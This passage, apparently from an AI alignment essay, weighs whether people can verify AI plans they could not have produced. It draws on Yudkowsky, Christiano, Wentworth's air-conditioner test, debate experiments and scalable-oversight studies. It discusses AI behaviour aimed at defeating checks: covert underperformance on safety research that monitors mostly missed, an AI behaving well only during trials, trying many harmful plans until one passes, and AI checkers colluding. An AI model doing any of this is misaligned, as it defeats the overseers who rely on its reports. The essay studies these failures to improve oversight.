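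An AI would start with plenty of data about human minds, because AI systems train on the many things people have written about how to persuade, comfort and deceive one another. A strict box would slow any further learning about its operators by giving the AI few chances to try things on people and see what happened. Yudkowsky doesn't mention this advantage of boxing in item 36, although a box couldn't undo what the AI had learned in training.

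## Can people check a plan they could not have made?

A box limits what an AI can do to the people around it. A more ambitious proposal lets the AI write plans for important things, but no plan is carried out until people have read and approved it. Yudkowsky rejects this proposal in items 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*. People often cite the air conditioner in support of these items, but it doesn't appear in any of them.

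In item 28, Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than us in some domain will consider options we never would, so we can't retrace its search or foresee all the consequences of its choice. He adds in item 29 that a plan's real consequences depend on a vast environment we only partly understand, so we can't determine them by inspecting the plan.

Item 30 is about *pivotal acts*, Yudkowsky's term for large actions that prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and doesn't recommend doing it. If people could already carry out a pivotal act, they wouldn't need the AI. So the plan must rely on something the AI has worked out and people haven't, which means people can't work out everything the plan would do. He concludes that there is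 no pivotal plan that people could check and then safely use.

People's failure to find a plan doesn't by itself show that they can't check it. A burglar who can't work out a safe's combination can test it in seconds once someone tells him. What the AI knows and we don't might be like the combination, which we can check by trying it, or like the relation between pressure and temperature, without which the blueprint is no help. Item 30 doesn't establish which. It also sets a high standard for checking, since nobody knows *all* the results of building a bridge, and people only need to rule out the disastrous ones. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when he adds that you couldn't be sure of catching even a human as smart as yourself who was trying to fool you.

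Yudkowsky told Lex Fridman that people also can't train an AI to do what they can't verify. Training rewards an AI for output that its judges approve of. If the judges can't tell a good plan from one that only looks good, they reward both, and the one that only looks good may be easier for the AI to produce. A weak check therefore does harm well before anyone relies on it for safety, because it shapes what the AI learns to write.

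### Generation and verification

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied to the essay later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He says Yudkowsky's claim about checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In research and development, he writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", meaning that checking someone else's solution is much easier than producing one.

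When a reader asked for examples, Christiano said that recognising a good computer-science paper is easier than writing one, and that telling whether a chip works is much easier than building it, especially if you can run programs on it.

Checking an answer isn't always easier than finding it. A novice who sees Deep Blue's move can't confirm that it is the best one without doing much the same search. Anybody can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will. Even where checking a plan is far easier than producing it, checking could still be beyond anyone alive if an AI's plans become a thousand times harder to produce.

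Christiano also doesn't accept that safety depends on one pivotal act, and this disagreement matters at least as much as the first. He thinks AIs could lower the risk gradually, for example by advancing alignment research or demonstrating the danger convincingly. People would then check many modest contributions instead of judging a single plan to burn every GPU on Earth.

Christiano also concedes that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were already running on a server farm. He doubts that any fixed source of reward would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise, and is most hopeful about rewards that get smarter in parallel with the AI. This partly answers the remark about training, because judges with better tools can verify more and so train for more, but only as long as the tools keep up with the AI.

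### A different air conditioner

The main argument against Christiano also involves an air conditioner, but it differs from Yudkowsky's. In 2022 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, complained about the top-rated new portable air conditioner on Amazon, which had only one hose and an average rating of 4.7 stars out of five.

*Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth's plan for testing such a machine, explains the flaw. A one-hose machine draws in air from the room, splits it into two streams and pumps heat from one to the other. It returns the cool air to the room and blows the hot air out of the window, so warm air from outside leaks into the house to replace it. A two-hose machine avoids this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth thought that buyers felt the cool air in front of the machine but didn't notice its effect on the rest of the house, so manufacturers had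 no reason to add a cheap second hose.

Christiano thought the flaw was real but smaller than Wentworth made out. He estimated the share of the cooling that a one-hose machine loses as

(T_outdoor − T_indoor) / (T_exhaust − T_indoor)

The top of the fraction is proportional to the heat that outdoor air brings into the house, and the bottom to the heat that the same amount of exhaust air takes out. If it is 32 °C outside and 27 °C inside, and the exhaust is at 54 °C, the loss is about a fifth.

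Wentworth then attached a cardboard second hose to his own machine and hung nine thermometers around a bedroom. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase the temperature difference between the room and the outdoors by at least 50%, and his median guess was that the difference would double. Christiano predicted an increase of 33–43%. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that both predictions were too high. With the fan on high, the room was 10.4 °C cooler than outdoors with one hose and 12.3 °C cooler with two, an increase of 19%. With the fan on low, the increase was 10%.

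The room stayed 7.3 °C cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, so most of the indoor-outdoor temperature difference had nothing to do with the air conditioner. When Wentworth instead compared the indoor temperatures with those in that control run, one hose cooled the room by 1.4 °C and two hoses by 2.8 °C, which is the doubling he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he hadn't planned it in advance. They should be, because it was cooler outside during the control run, and a different correction gives a different result. Subtracting 7.3 °C from each of the original indoor-outdoor differences gives 3.1 °C and 5.0 °C, a ratio of about 1.6.

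Commenting on the results, Christiano said the experiment hadn't meaningfully changed his estimate of a 25–30% loss. He later raised it to 35–40%, because the air that leaks in also carries moisture that the machine has to condense. At 40%, a second hose would increase the cooling by about two thirds. He still thought that Wentworth misunderstood what buyers wanted and what a second hose cost them. Another commenter found that only 3 of the 694 portable air conditioners at a large Dutch retailer had two hoses, and took this as strong evidence that the market was meeting people's needs. But two-hose models would also be rare if hardly any buyers had noticed the problem.

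Professional testers didn't do much better than the buyers. The review site Wirecutter measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine, and the official US efficiency rating gave 80% of its weight to conditions in which it was 1.6 °C hotter outside than in. This is a good example of people failing to check something whose physics they could have learned at school, but it is only one example, and Wentworth admits he cherry-picked it. A handful of people on the internet also worked out most of the problem once they were looking for it.

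Christiano had overestimated the exhaust temperature and overlooked a point about how air leaks through a house, and the two errors happened to cancel out. He hadn't thought of the point about leaks himself, but he could follow it when another commenter explained it, and he connected this with his view that verification is easier than generation. Wentworth objects that you often don't know what to look at until somebody tells you. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he applies this to the hope that AIs will do most of the work of alignment. He expects the results to be bad in ways that the people who ordered the work won't notice, and he expects the same of most of the goods in his house.

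### Unknown laws and deception

The two air conditioners illustrate opposite mistakes. Medieval people would reject a design that works, and the only harm would be that they stay hot. Amazon's customers approve of a design with a hidden flaw, which is the mistake to worry about when an AI submits a plan. Ignorance like that of the medieval people can also lead checkers to approve a harmful plan, if it would cause the harm in a way they would never expect to work.

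Nobody in either story is trying to deceive anyone. Deception is a separate problem that can make checks fail even when the checkers know all the relevant science. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

A deceptive designer can also choose which flaws the checker gets to see. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that a check catches 99% of harmful plans. If an AI can predict the check's verdict and privately tries *k* independent harmful plans, the chance that at least one would pass is

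1 − 0.99ᵏ

With 100 plans that is about 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The same check would be excellent against honest mistakes.

Checkers' one great advantage is that they can refuse anything they don't understand. This protects them from plans that look strange, but not from plans that look fine. It may also lead them to refuse the most useful plans, and much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about how much would be lost this way. Yudkowsky thinks a careful checker would have to refuse every plan powerful enough to save the world, while Christiano expects plenty of valuable work to remain.

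### Asking the AI to explain

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. Some explanations might need more memory or speed than a brain has, but he thinks computers can make up the difference. If he is right, no superintelligence would have powers permanently beyond us in the way an air conditioner is beyond a chimpanzee.

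Recent mathematics gives this some support. When the AI model GPT-5.4 Pro proved a 1966 conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, its approach surprised Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years. Lichtman, Terence Tao and others then developed the idea, partly with AI help, into a method that settles several other conjectures.

But Deutsch's claim is about what people can eventually understand. It doesn't guarantee that they will understand a plan before the deadline, or that the explanation they get is true. The French editor who attributed the cold air from a pump to evaporation had a sensible but false explanation. Deutsch's test is that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that you can't change its details without making it fail to account for the facts. This test helps people reject vague explanations, but it is less useful when an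 explanation is true but incomplete. In 1930, somebody could have explained the cooling cycle of a CFC refrigerator perfectly without mentioning that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

### Trying it out

People could test an AI's plan on a small scale, much as they could run the air conditioner for an afternoon. That may be enough for a new battery or a piece of software, but it would miss slow or cumulative harms like those of CFCs. Some plans can't be tested on a small scale. Yudkowsky points out that you don't get a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice.

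Yudkowsky's deeper worry, in item 3 of the essay, is that we learn from failures only if we survive them. An AI capable of killing everyone has to be safe the first time it gets the opportunity. Christiano agrees, but accuses him of sliding from this to the claim that earlier experiments can't teach us anything about alignment. Researchers can build toy versions of the failures they fear and see which remedies work. Christiano thinks the harder problem is institutional, since nothing forces a company to solve alignment before building the more powerful system.

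How much people can learn from the toy versions depends partly on whether the AI knows it is in one. An AI that recognises a trial can behave well until the trial ends, which an air conditioner cannot do. The trial also has to measure the right thing. Wentworth planned his test in public and invited criticism, but he still chose a measure that mostly reflected how cool the room was without the air conditioner.

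### Formal proof

Mathematicians have the best checks of anyone, but when Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, nobody found the error in it for eleven years. Proof assistants such as Lean make such errors much less likely. These programs check every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules, so it doesn't matter how clever or devious the author was.

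OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Computer scientists had based many other results on this hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of values to *n* true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a long list, where each condition involves up to three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Checking one takes a single pass through the list, but the hypothesis was that finding one that works takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. The refutation came with a proof that Lean had checked, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

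This is a clear case of people checking something they had been unable to produce. They knew the result was right without having to trust the AI, and they soon had simpler proofs. The case counts against any blanket claim that people can't verify superhuman work, but it doesn't refute item 30, because a theorem about 3-SAT is true or false whatever happens in the outside world.

For a plan in the real world, somebody first has to state precisely what the proof should establish. The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of a buyer whose AI supplies a mathematical proof that a certain fridge best serves the buyer's long-term values. Even if every step were valid, the buyer couldn't tell whether the proof starts from the right description of those values. Software has a milder version of the problem, since writing down exactly what a program should do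 can take as much work as writing the program. Stating "this plan won't kill anyone" precisely enough to prove is harder still, because it would need a correct model of everything the plan might affect, and the model would leave out any law of nature that people hadn't discovered.

### Help from other AIs

If people can't find the flaw in a plan, another AI might find it for them. Christiano has suggested that it is easier to recognise an argument that a chip is useless than to design a useless chip that looks good. *Debate* is based on the same idea. In it, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge.

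Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, while the debaters had read it and could quote from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. These judges lacked facts that the debaters had, rather like the medieval observer, and debate made up much of the difference. But the judges could rely on the quotations because a program checked them against the story, and an AI that cites an undiscovered fact about the human brain has no such text to quote.

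In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight is affected by the gap in strength between an overseer and the system it oversees. They had AI models of different strengths play four games that pit an overseer against a system trying to get past it, and fitted curves to the results. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a gap at which the stronger side should win about ten contests out of eleven. Even with the best arrangement of intermediate AIs, each overseeing a stronger one, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game about spotting hidden traitors), 10.0% for finding a backdoor that the stronger system had hidden in code, and 9.4% for a war game.

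Of the four games, finding a backdoor is the most like inspecting a blueprint, and the overseer would miss the backdoor nine times out of ten. The figures come from particular games and from models now well behind the best, so they don't predict how a future system would do. But they suggest that the size of the gap matters a great deal, and that a method can work much better for settling arguments than for finding something hidden.

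They also assume that the overseer is on our side. In item 35, Yudkowsky imagines one AI checking another's design for tiny machines, where each AI secretly wants something that people don't. The checker might approve the design in return for a share of what the designer gains, and the people relying on the checker would see only that the design had passed.
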